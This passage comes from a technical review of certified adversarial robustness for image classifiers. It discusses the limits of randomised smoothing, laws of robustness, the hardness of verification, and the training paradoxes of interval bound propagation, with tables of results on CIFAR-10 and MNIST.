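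Their explicit inequality is weak for images as small as CIFAR-10's. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, it requires typical noise of at least 22/255 per colour value, which would leave many images recognisable. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 2.6 for the same guarantee, more than twice the brightness range. The inequality leaves open whether some other noise could do much better than Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. For the larger ImageNet photographs, it requires noise of at least 155/255, which would damage images badly.

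Some data sets can be classified accurately even under large noise. Suppose all d inputs equal 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. A base classifier that checks the sign of their sum can average out the noise. When the noise on each input has a standard deviation of √d/2, the classifier still labels 97.7% of noisy copies correctly, which certifies an ℓ2 radius of √d and so an ℓ∞ radius of 1 in any dimension. The dimension theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but randomised smoothing can still succeed on some data sets.

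Cohen and colleagues similarly note that enlarging an image from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels repeats each pixel 16 times, so a classifier can average over the copies and tolerate four times as much noise. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher dimension does the most harm when the added coordinates lack this redundancy.

The ℓ2 result by Wu and colleagues may seem to contradict the formula for R, which doesn't shrink with dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives their bound as

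r < (5/√d) × (radius of a ball that contains a share p_A/(1 − 0.0000005) of the noise).

Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and the bound is about 5σ, which is larger than the radius that 100,000 samples can certify. The ℓ2 radius shrinks with dimension only if the total length of the noise grows more slowly than √d.

### Using more information

The limits on the certified radius apply to certificates that use only label probabilities. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) states the same condition in its review of the field and notes that few researchers have tried to get round the limits.

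One extra fact about the base classifier can greatly increase the certified radius. Suppose the classifier looks only at the first coordinate, and an input lies 1 away from its boundary. Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of only about 1/55 for 3,072 coordinates. Knowing that the classifier ignores the other coordinates lets us certify the full ℓ∞ radius of 1.

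*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* also measures the label probabilities under a second noise distribution. This excludes some of the worst-case base classifiers that the usual certificate has to allow for. Under assumptions that the paper calls mild, it can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows like √d, where d is the input dimension. Dividing by √d would give an ℓ∞ radius that doesn't shrink with dimension. The assumptions concern the base classifier, so the result doesn't cover every network.

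### What exact probabilities would allow

Suppose a base classifier is right within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of an image and wrong everywhere else. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise mostly stays within that distance only if σ is below about 0.009. Randomised smoothing with 100,000 samples can then certify a radius of at most 0.034, which is more than 90% smaller than the original 0.5.

Exact probabilities would eliminate this loss. As σ shrinks, p_A approaches 1 so quickly that the radius in Cohen and colleagues' formula approaches 0.5. But certifying a radius of even 0.45 would require showing that the noisy copies are misclassified with probability below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰, which no sample could confirm. The same argument works for ℓ∞ with box-shaped noise whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞²/(2σ²)).

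The dimension theorems therefore matter when probabilities stay some distance from 1, as estimated probabilities always do. In Blum and colleagues' inequality, for example, the required noise shrinks to zero as the lead δ approaches 100%. If the probabilities were known exactly and the noise and base classifier could be chosen freely, smoothing could come arbitrarily close to the best robust accuracy.

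Only the classification task itself can limit every method, as it does when perturbation balls of different classes overlap.

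## Could network size, data or computing time set the ceiling?

On specially constructed tasks, too small a network, too little data or too little computing time can each keep certified accuracy far below the best robust accuracy. Nobody has shown that this happens on photographs. A large enough network removes the first limit and a large enough data set removes the second, but a shortage of computing time can be permanent in practice.

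Published scores measure accuracy on new inputs, while the best-known theorem about network size concerns the training set.

### Fitting noisy labels with a gentle slope

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n inputs, each with d measurements and a label between −1 and 1. If the model fits the labels more closely than their noise level, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at least of order

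√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the error falls below the noise. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, which forces a slope of order √d. Keeping the slope constant takes about nd parameters.

The theorem assumes noisy labels, parameters of reasonable size, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, as high-dimensional Gaussian data does. Under isoperimetry, any function with a gentle slope has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, so it rarely matches random labels. The chance that a single function with slope L matches n coin-flip labels on d-dimensional inputs is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

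CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The largest LipNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 has 256 million parameters, which exceeds this estimate.

The estimate is very rough, however. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with explicit constants. For Gaussian data with the n and d of CIFAR-10, its formula guarantees a slope of at least 1 only if the model has about 150 parameters or fewer, even when the labels are coin flips. Peter did not optimise the constants, so the true threshold may be much higher, but the proven one is too low to matter in practice for this benchmark.

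The number of pixels may also be the wrong dimension to use. On MNIST, nd is 47 million, yet Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters. They suggest using an effective dimension, the number of independent ways in which real images vary. An effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST, and the same range would give 0.75 to 7.5 million for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the two billion in the largest LipNeXt model. They call this comparison highly speculative.

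More importantly, the law does not limit the robust accuracy of models that don't fit the noise in the training labels. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a threshold at zero has the best possible robust accuracy and almost no parameters. It misclassifies about 2.3% of the training inputs, however many there are, because their labels are noise, so the law does not apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

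### Later versions of the law

Several papers have removed assumptions from the law. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. They also proved that any function that fits the noisy labels must have a slope of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. This second bound is negligible for CIFAR-10, since 50,000^(1/3072) is 1.004.

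The original conjecture concerned networks with one hidden layer and weights of any size, which Bubeck and Sellke's proof did not cover. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves it up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. The paper also constructs a ReLU network with 2n hidden neurons that fits n well-separated, high-dimensional data points with a bounded slope. For CIFAR-10, such a network would have 100,000 hidden neurons and about 307 million input weights.

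Rescaling a classifier's scores changes the slope but not the labels, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. The paper proves that, under isoperimetry and label noise, a classifier with about n parameters that fits its training data has an average distance of order 1/√d. A constant distance again requires about nd parameters.

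They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy, and the measured distances grew with width. This agrees with the theorem, but the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, and the distances were measured with attacks, which can overestimate them.

Size alone may not be enough either. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed non-robust at every size, while another became robust at about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove that compressing a large network into a small one gains at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the original, so compression doesn't avoid the law.

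### A certified network that memorises CIFAR-10

An explicit construction shows that about nd stored numbers are also enough for interval certificates on the training set. Suppose any two images from different classes differ by at least 2ε + g in some colour value, where g is a small gap. For each stored image a, define

s(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − aᵢ − ε) + ReLU(aᵢ − ε − xᵢ)]
b(x) = ReLU(1 − s(x)/g).

Throughout the ball around a, every term of s is zero, so interval analysis gives exactly 1 for b. In the ball around an image of another class, at least one term stays at or above g, so interval analysis gives exactly 0 for b. If each class score is the sum of the b values for that class's images, interval analysis certifies every training image.

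The network needs 6,145 neurons per image, or about 307 million in total. But the formula fixes most of its weights, and the only information it stores is the images and their labels, about 154 million numbers. On a new photograph, all ten scores are almost always zero, because every stored image differs from it too much in at least one colour value.

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for ordinary robustness. A ReLU network with about nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly fit any n well-separated training inputs of dimension d. They also proved that some data sets need at least on the order of √(nd) weights. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million and √(nd) is about 12,000, so the number of weights needed is uncertain even for memorisation.

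The general construction behind the interval approximation theorem is far larger because it has to cover the whole input space. For CIFAR-10, each bump takes 12,290 neurons in Wang and colleagues' version and 30,717 in Baader and colleagues', which is practical. But the construction may need a bump for every grid cell, which means about 10⁹²⁵ bumps even with only two cells per colour value.

### New inputs can require an exponentially large network

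Li and colleagues also proved that robust accuracy on new inputs can require a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes and they are far enough apart for a perfect robust classifier to exist.

Their proof places inputs on a grid in every coordinate except the last, which is slightly above or below ½ and determines the label. An ordinary classifier only has to check the last coordinate. But an attacker can push any input across ½, so a robust classifier must work out the label from the grid position. The proof allows every possible assignment of labels to grid positions, so a robust network has to store roughly one bit for each position.

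At a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 coordinates has room for 15 grid values, which gives about 10³⁶¹² positions. For some assignments of labels to these positions, any network that is too small fails on at least about 10% of the inputs, even with the best possible weights. The same holds for most other types of model in use.

The theorem therefore proves that well-separated classes can still be hard to classify robustly. But it relies on labels that follow no pattern from one grid position to the next, whereas photographs of horses have much in common. If the classes of CIFAR-10 were this irregular, no network of ordinary size could certify 65% of new images at 2/255.

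### Robustness can need more examples

The amount of data can limit every training algorithm, even one with unlimited computing time and a network of any size. In a Gaussian example, each input has 3,072 measurements. The positive class is centred at an unknown point θ and the negative class at −θ. Each coordinate of θ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation 5. The attacker can change every measurement by up to 0.5.

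Given the training examples, one can calculate exactly what they reveal about θ, and then apply the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues for Gaussian classes. The results are the best accuracies that any algorithm can achieve on average:

| Training examples | Best ordinary accuracy | Best robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 54% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

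One example gives only a weak hint about each coordinate of θ, but the 3,072 hints together are enough for a good ordinary classifier. The attacker can cancel the roughly 99% of hints that are smaller than 0.5. More examples strengthen the hints and remove the limit.

If the number of measurements, d, grows and the noise grows just enough that one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly like √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Schmidt et al. proved in 2018 that robustness needs extra data of this kind in the ℓ∞ norm. Li et al. list extensions to other norms by Bhagoji et al. and Dan et al., and a study of linear classifiers on separated data by Bhattacharjee et al.

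Nobody knows how many photographs are needed to classify CIFAR-10 robustly. The gains from generated images suggest that current methods could still get more out of the existing 50,000 training images. A generator trained only on those images adds no information about the classes, so an ideal algorithm would gain nothing from its output. However, the generated set used for LipNeXt also reflects some outside information.

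### Verifying and converting networks

Exact verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the formula

(A or not B or C) and (not A or B or D).

A network can represent the formula with one input for each letter, a few neurons for each bracket, and an output that is high only if both brackets are true. Checking whether the output can ever be high is then the same as checking whether any choice of true and false satisfies the formula. For long formulas, this is the standard NP-hard problem. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a violation of a network's specification is NP-hard, and Wang and colleagues obtain the same result from their encoding.

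Wang and colleagues also prove that approximate answers are no easier to compute. For outputs between 0 and 1 and any δ below ½, they can build the network so that its maximum is above ½ + δ if the formula has a solution and at most ½ − δ otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the maximum is therefore enough to tell whether a solution exists. An error of at most ½ is trivial to achieve by always answering ½. A small perturbation radius doesn't help in the worst case, since the first layer can magnify the ball to any size.

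So no efficient program can turn every network into an equivalent one that interval analysis handles precisely, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Such a program would make it possible to solve the puzzles efficiently, by converting the network and running interval analysis on the result. A richer abstract domain doesn't avoid the problem, because any fast and precise analysis of the converted network would also give the range.

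This means there may be no quick way to find the interval-friendly counterpart of De Palma's teacher network, which withstands most attacks but can be certified on almost no inputs. But the theorem is about the time needed to convert an arbitrary network. It doesn't prove that the counterpart must be large or that training a certifiable network from the start is hard, and interval analysis itself is fast on every network.

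### A small certifiable network that no efficient algorithm can learn

Limited computing time can also prevent training from finding a good network, even when one exists. The simplest examples use a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into one output bit. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the outputs from coin flips. Cryptographers believe such functions exist, and much of modern encryption depends on them.

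Suppose every input contains 128 random bits, written as zeros and ones. Another bit gives the label, but is flipped whenever the pseudorandom function of the 128 bits is 1. The last measurement gives the label directly, but as a small value, either +0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary classifier can score 100% by reading this last measurement.

At ε = 0.2, an attacker can set the faint measurement to zero. A classifier then has to compute the pseudorandom function for bits that were not in its training data. An efficient training algorithm that reached a robust accuracy noticeably above 50% would break the encryption.

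A network with the key built in avoids this difficulty. It rounds each bit to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.2 has no effect, then computes the function and recovers the label. Two nested ReLUs per bit can do the rounding, and interval analysis then gives an exact value for every later neuron. The network is small and has 100% certified accuracy.

Data are not the obstacle either. Each training example reveals one output of the function, so a few hundred examples normally contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key. But finding that key could mean trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys, and every extra bit in the key doubles the work. Two 2019 papers, one by Bubeck and colleagues and the other by Degwekar and colleagues, also describe tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one.

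### How much of this applies to photographs

The limits differ in whether better training or more resources would remove them:

| Limit | Concerns | Could a better training algorithm avoid it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of order √(nd/p) | fitting noisy training labels | no | more parameters, or leaving the noise unfitted |
| Slope of order n^(1/d) | fitting noisy training labels | no | leaving the noise unfitted |
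| Exponential network size | new inputs, worst-case labels | no | a vastly larger network, or more regular classes |
| Extra examples in the Gaussian task | new inputs | no | more examples |
| Converting arbitrary networks | a given network | yes, by training for certificates directly | – |
| Task with a secret key | new inputs | only an inefficient one | the key, or an enormous search |

The usual reason to expect photographs to be easier than the worst case is that they have low-dimensional structure. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about ten numbers can describe a 784-pixel MNIST digit. They prove that if the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension k, a network of size roughly exponential in k, rather than in the input dimension d, is enough for perfect robust accuracy. They also prove that some exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

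However, their upper bound assumes that the attacker stays on the surface. An ordinary ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel separately, producing images that no camera or pen would. Certified accuracy has to cover those images too. The bound is also enormous. At k = 10, with classes 0.4 apart and a radius of 0.1, it is about 10¹⁶³ parameters if its unspecified constants are set to 1. Real networks do well on MNIST with far fewer, so intrinsic dimension explains only part of why digits are easier. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether the law of robustness fails when the effective dimension is small.

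Human vision is better evidence that photographs contain no equivalent of a secret key. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, people scored about 90% on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. If their true robust accuracy is anywhere near that, a robust classifier of manageable size exists and a brain can learn it, though the brain learns from far more visual experience than the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10's training set.

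## Is training what holds certified accuracy down?

Training does hold certified accuracy down at small radii, where a better training method has raised it without changing the size of the networks. At large radii, nobody has shown a clear gain of this kind, and network size and design may matter more.

Networks trained with loose interval bounds usually reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter bounds, even though a tighter relaxation certifies more inputs on an ordinary network. This paradox first led researchers to suspect that training holds certified accuracy down.

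### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on a fixed MNIST network with ordinary training.

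Two of the relaxations are hybrids. hBox tracks exact linear relations through the network but uses intervals for any ReLU that could be either on or off. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the inner layers and DeepPoly for the final bounds.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
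| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Intervals came first in five of the six combinations of data set and network. In the sixth, a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, CROWN-IBP (R) led by 0.7 points.

A perfect optimiser would never do worse with hBox than with intervals. hBox is strictly tighter, so on any given network, including the best one for intervals, it certifies every input that intervals certify. Some weights for the MNIST network in the table therefore let hBox certify at least 86.8% of the images, but training with hBox fell three percentage points short of that. The shortfall was nine points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on a fully connected MNIST network.

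This proves that training with hBox works badly. The better networks it failed to find are the interval-trained ones, so the result doesn't prove that anyone could beat those.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox by two properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights causes only a tiny change in the bounds. One example is the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and w is the only adjustable parameter. Its true minimum is 1 whenever w is at most 1, and interval bounds give exactly that value.

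DeepPoly bounds the ReLU from below with whichever of two lines leaves the smaller region. When w is at most 0, it uses the flat line, and the lower bound is 1. When w is slightly above 0, it uses the sloping line, and the bound is w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero.

Suppose training has to make this bound small. Starting at w = 0.5, gradient descent reduces w, and the bound falls with it. If a step takes w below zero, the bound jumps back up to 1. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent gets stuck.

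Sensitivity measures how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. For the neuron ReLU(wx + 1) with w above 1 and the same range of x, intervals give a lower bound of 0, while the zonotope relaxation gives

(1 − w²)/(2w).

The next layer adds up many such fractions with different denominators, and the degree of the result grows with every layer. With 100 neurons per layer and two ReLU layers, the degree can reach up to 60,000, according to the formula of Jovanović and colleagues. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Interval bounds, by contrast, remain piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, however deep the network is.

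Only intervals are both continuous and insensitive, which is consistent with their lead over the other relaxations. But the two properties don't explain how the others rank. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP (R), which lacks both properties, beat hBox and the zonotope relaxation, which each lack only one.

In a more controlled experiment, researchers deliberately loosened interval bounds. Widening every interval by 2 at each end before each ReLU reduced certified accuracy on MNIST from 85.4%, with almost no widening, to 73.4%. They then varied the widening between 0 and 2 in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bounds tighter on average than a constant widening of 2 but adds jumps. Certified accuracy was 78.3% with one jump per unit and 24.9% with 300.

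Jumps therefore seem to do harm even when average tightness stays the same. However, adding jumps also makes the bounds steeper between them. At 300 jumps per unit, the slope is 601 instead of 1, so extreme gradients may cause some of the harm.

### Training on a smoothed loss

If jumps and curves in the loss are the problem, smoothing it should let tight relaxations outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss over random Gaussian changes to the weights. They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and has shallower local minima.

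In the example with the jump at w = 0, the slope of the smoothed bound is

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, this slope is negative at w = −0.2, so gradient descent moves w back across the jump to a minimum near 0.26. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound is still almost flat at w = −0.5, and gradient descent stays stuck. With σ = 1, the minimum moves to about −0.3, on the wrong side of the jump. The amount of noise therefore has to suit the loss.

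Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of randomly changed weights and estimates the slope from the differences. They trained a three-layer convolutional network this way, starting from a network trained against attacks, and certified all networks with the same complete verifier. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

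| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary gradient | 91.23 | 88.76 | 90.04 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGPE | 87.02 | 90.23 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | ordinary gradient | 77.23 | 70.55 | 66.69 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGPE | 74.00 | 71.95 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary gradient | 37.69 | 35.75 | 36.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGPE | 34.09 | 37.51 | 38.95 |
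| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary gradient | 25.72 | 22.66 | 22.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGPE | 21.75 | 21.40 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beats intervals in all four settings, reversing the order, but partly because intervals do three to four points worse under PGPE. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepPoly loses accuracy too, and comes first only because intervals lose more. At both large radii, the best network overall is still the one trained with intervals and ordinary gradients.

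PGPE is a weak optimiser. It used 256 samples per step, which explore only 128 directions in a space with one dimension per weight, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The second approximation, RGS, is up to 40 times faster because it simply averages the gradients at two randomly changed settings of the weights. This allowed Balauca and colleagues to train five-layer networks and compare them with carefully tuned interval-based methods:

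| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Parameters | Best interval-based method (%) | DeepPoly with RGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 166,000 | 96.28 | 97.15 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.25 million | 97.17 | 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 281,000 | 53.81 | 54.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.25 million | 56.36 | 59.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.17 million | 18.07 | 19.73 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 166,000 | 88.68 | 87.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 281,000 | 29.62 | 25.25 |

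The small-radius results are the best evidence that training holds certified accuracy down. With the same architecture and verifier, a different training method produced networks with higher certified accuracy. The gain was three points on the larger CIFAR-10 network.

It is less clear that smoothing away the jumps caused the gain. Averaging gradients misses the jumps, because the gradients on either side don't reflect them. In the example, RGS would compute only the first term of the slope, Φ(w/σ), which is always positive, so it would still push w past the jump. But the noise does help tight relaxations in particular. On the three-layer MNIST network at radius 0.1, RGS raised DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88% but lowered intervals from 91.23% to 90.46%. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute to the paradox.

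The paradox also depends on the setting. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, DeepPoly reached 53.16% without smoothing, compared with 45.36% for plain intervals. The 53.81% in the table came from MTL-IBP.

At large radii, DeepPoly with RGS did better when training started from interval-trained weights. It then reached 88.69% on MNIST and 29.25% on CIFAR-10, about level with the best interval-based methods. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require stronger regularisation (tighter restrictions on the network) than DeepPoly provides.

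### What interval training does to a network

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this regularisation in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define a network's tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains its outputs, divided by the width that intervals compute. (Jovanović and colleagues used the word for a property of a relaxation.) For example, if two hidden neurons both copy x and the output is the first minus half the second, the output is x/2. For x between −1 and 1, the true width is 1 and the interval width is 3, so the tightness is 1/3.

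For a network with two linear layers and no ReLUs, tightness is 1 only if all the paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign, where the sign of a path is the sign of the product of its weights. Suppose every hidden neuron connects to every input and every output. Then the network can't output both x + y and x − y with exact intervals, because the three positive input-output relations would force the fourth to be positive too, and y has a negative sign in x − y. With ten inputs and ten outputs, training could choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely if the intervals had to be exact.

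Tightness is very low in a network with random weights, before training. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, to about 0.056 for a hidden layer of 500 neurons, and exponentially with depth. Interval training raises it. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measured tightness within a ball so small that no ReLU switches on or off. In a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, tightness rose with the training radius to 0.98, while training against attacks hardly changed it.

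They also compared methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT doesn't use intervals, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak regulariser. The accuracies for both come from earlier publications.

| Method | ℓ∞ radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
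| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Attacks only | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, interval training gives a standard accuracy 18 points lower than training only against attacks, and at 8/255 the gap is 27 points. Most of that loss is unnecessary at 2/255, since IBP-R, with a tightness of only 0.033, reaches a certified accuracy almost 11 points higher than plain interval training. A strong verifier can certify such a network even though intervals can't. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

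### Trading soundness for freedom

The most successful recent ReLU methods loosen the restriction by training without a sound bound. This is safe because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

SABR's small box around the attacked input has radius λε. Setting λ = 1 gives interval training, and λ = 0 gives training against attacks. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes in an attack loss. TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest.

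The five-neuron network from the first section shows the trade. Around the input 0 at ε = 0.3, the true minimum is 0.7 and the interval bound is −0.2. An attack finds the minimum at 0.3. On the smaller box from 0.1 to 0.3, the interval bound is 0.4. The logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an output m, then comes out as follows:

| What training uses | Lowest output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.7 | 0.40 |
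| Intervals on the smaller box | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Equal mix of attack and full intervals | – | 0.60 |
| Intervals on the full box | −0.2 | 0.80 |

A higher loss pushes the network harder to become easy to certify. The two compromises push less, leaving the network freer to fit the data. But neither is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the true worst input may lie outside the smaller box, and the mix includes an attack loss that may be lower than the worst-case loss.

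When Mao and colleagues reduced λ on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, standard and certified accuracy both rose until λ fell to about 0.4. Tightness depended mostly on the size of the box, λε, and much less on ε itself. Training with λ = 0.25 at 8/255 should therefore restrict a network about as much as plain interval training at 2/255.

Nurlanov and colleagues loosen the restriction differently, by giving each training image its own radius. At each step, their method finds the largest radius at which intervals certify the image and tries to increase that radius. Among CIFAR-10 networks with 75% standard accuracy, this raised the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the maximum they allowed. A fixed radius may therefore waste capacity on images that the network can't yet certify, although the average radius doesn't directly determine certified accuracy at a benchmark radius.

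### Does interval training find the best network?

Interval bounds are easier to optimise than tighter ones, but training can still fail to find good networks. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and measured the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. That share peaked at seven layers and then fell.

Lack of capacity can't easily explain that fall, because a deeper network can match a shallower one's score if its extra layers are wide enough. Each extra layer can pass its input on unchanged, and since values are never negative after a ReLU, the intervals stay the same too. Overfitting isn't the cause either, because these are training images. The deeper networks must therefore have scored lower than they could have.

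In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) study interval training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, random initial weights and a fixed output layer. They prove that if the hidden layer is wide enough and the perturbation radius is small enough, then with high probability training reaches a point where intervals certify every training input.

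The permitted radius is tiny. It is at most of order

δ²λ₀²/(d^2.5 × n³),

where d is the number of measurements, n is the number of training inputs, δ is the allowed probability of failure and λ₀ is a number that depends on the data. With the d and n of CIFAR-10 and all other constants set to 1, this is about 10⁻²³, compared with 0.008 for 2/255. Above the permitted radius, even an infinitely wide network has no guarantee. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible limitation of interval training, but a missing guarantee doesn't mean that training fails. The proof also doesn't cover new inputs.

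### How much could better training add?

At 2/255, enlarging the network has helped more than smoothing the loss. MTL-IBP certifies 56.4% of CIFAR-10 images with 1.25 million parameters and about 63% with 17 million, a gain of roughly seven points. Smoothing added three points at the smaller size. Balauca and colleagues couldn't test smoothing on the larger network because DeepPoly takes too much computation. The gain from smoothing grew from one point to three between the two networks they did test, but it might shrink at 17 million parameters.

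Enlarging the standard network further brings smaller gains. Doubling its width raised SABR's certified accuracy from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. With plain intervals, certified accuracy rose slightly at 2/255 but fell from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255. These small gains could mean that size no longer matters, or that training makes poor use of the extra neurons.

At 8/255, network size or design explains the limit on certified accuracy about as well as training does. When trained purely against attacks, the standard seven-layer network scores less than seven points above its best certified score. If attack training comes close to the best this network can do, better certified training could add no more than that gap. SortNet's lead at this radius is evidence that a different design can help.

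Baader and colleagues suggest in their paper on convex relaxations that tighter relaxations could yield better networks if researchers overcame the optimisation problems. But they recommend studying multi-neuron methods, because single-neuron relaxations can't be exact even for max(x, y).

Training with multi-neuron relaxations appears to be untried, although Mao and colleagues name it as a new direction in their paper on those relaxations. In 2026, De Palma still describes intervals as the method of choice for training.

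PGPE could in principle train with multi-neuron bounds, since it needs no gradients. As a first step, Balauca and colleagues trained a very small MNIST network with α-CROWN, a version of DeepPoly that adjusts its lower lines to tighten the bounds. At radius 0.1 the network reached 85.15% certified accuracy, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly with PGPE and 82.46% for intervals with ordinary gradients. The main obstacle to using multi-neuron bounds is computing time, because PGPE would have to compute these slower bounds hundreds of times per training step.
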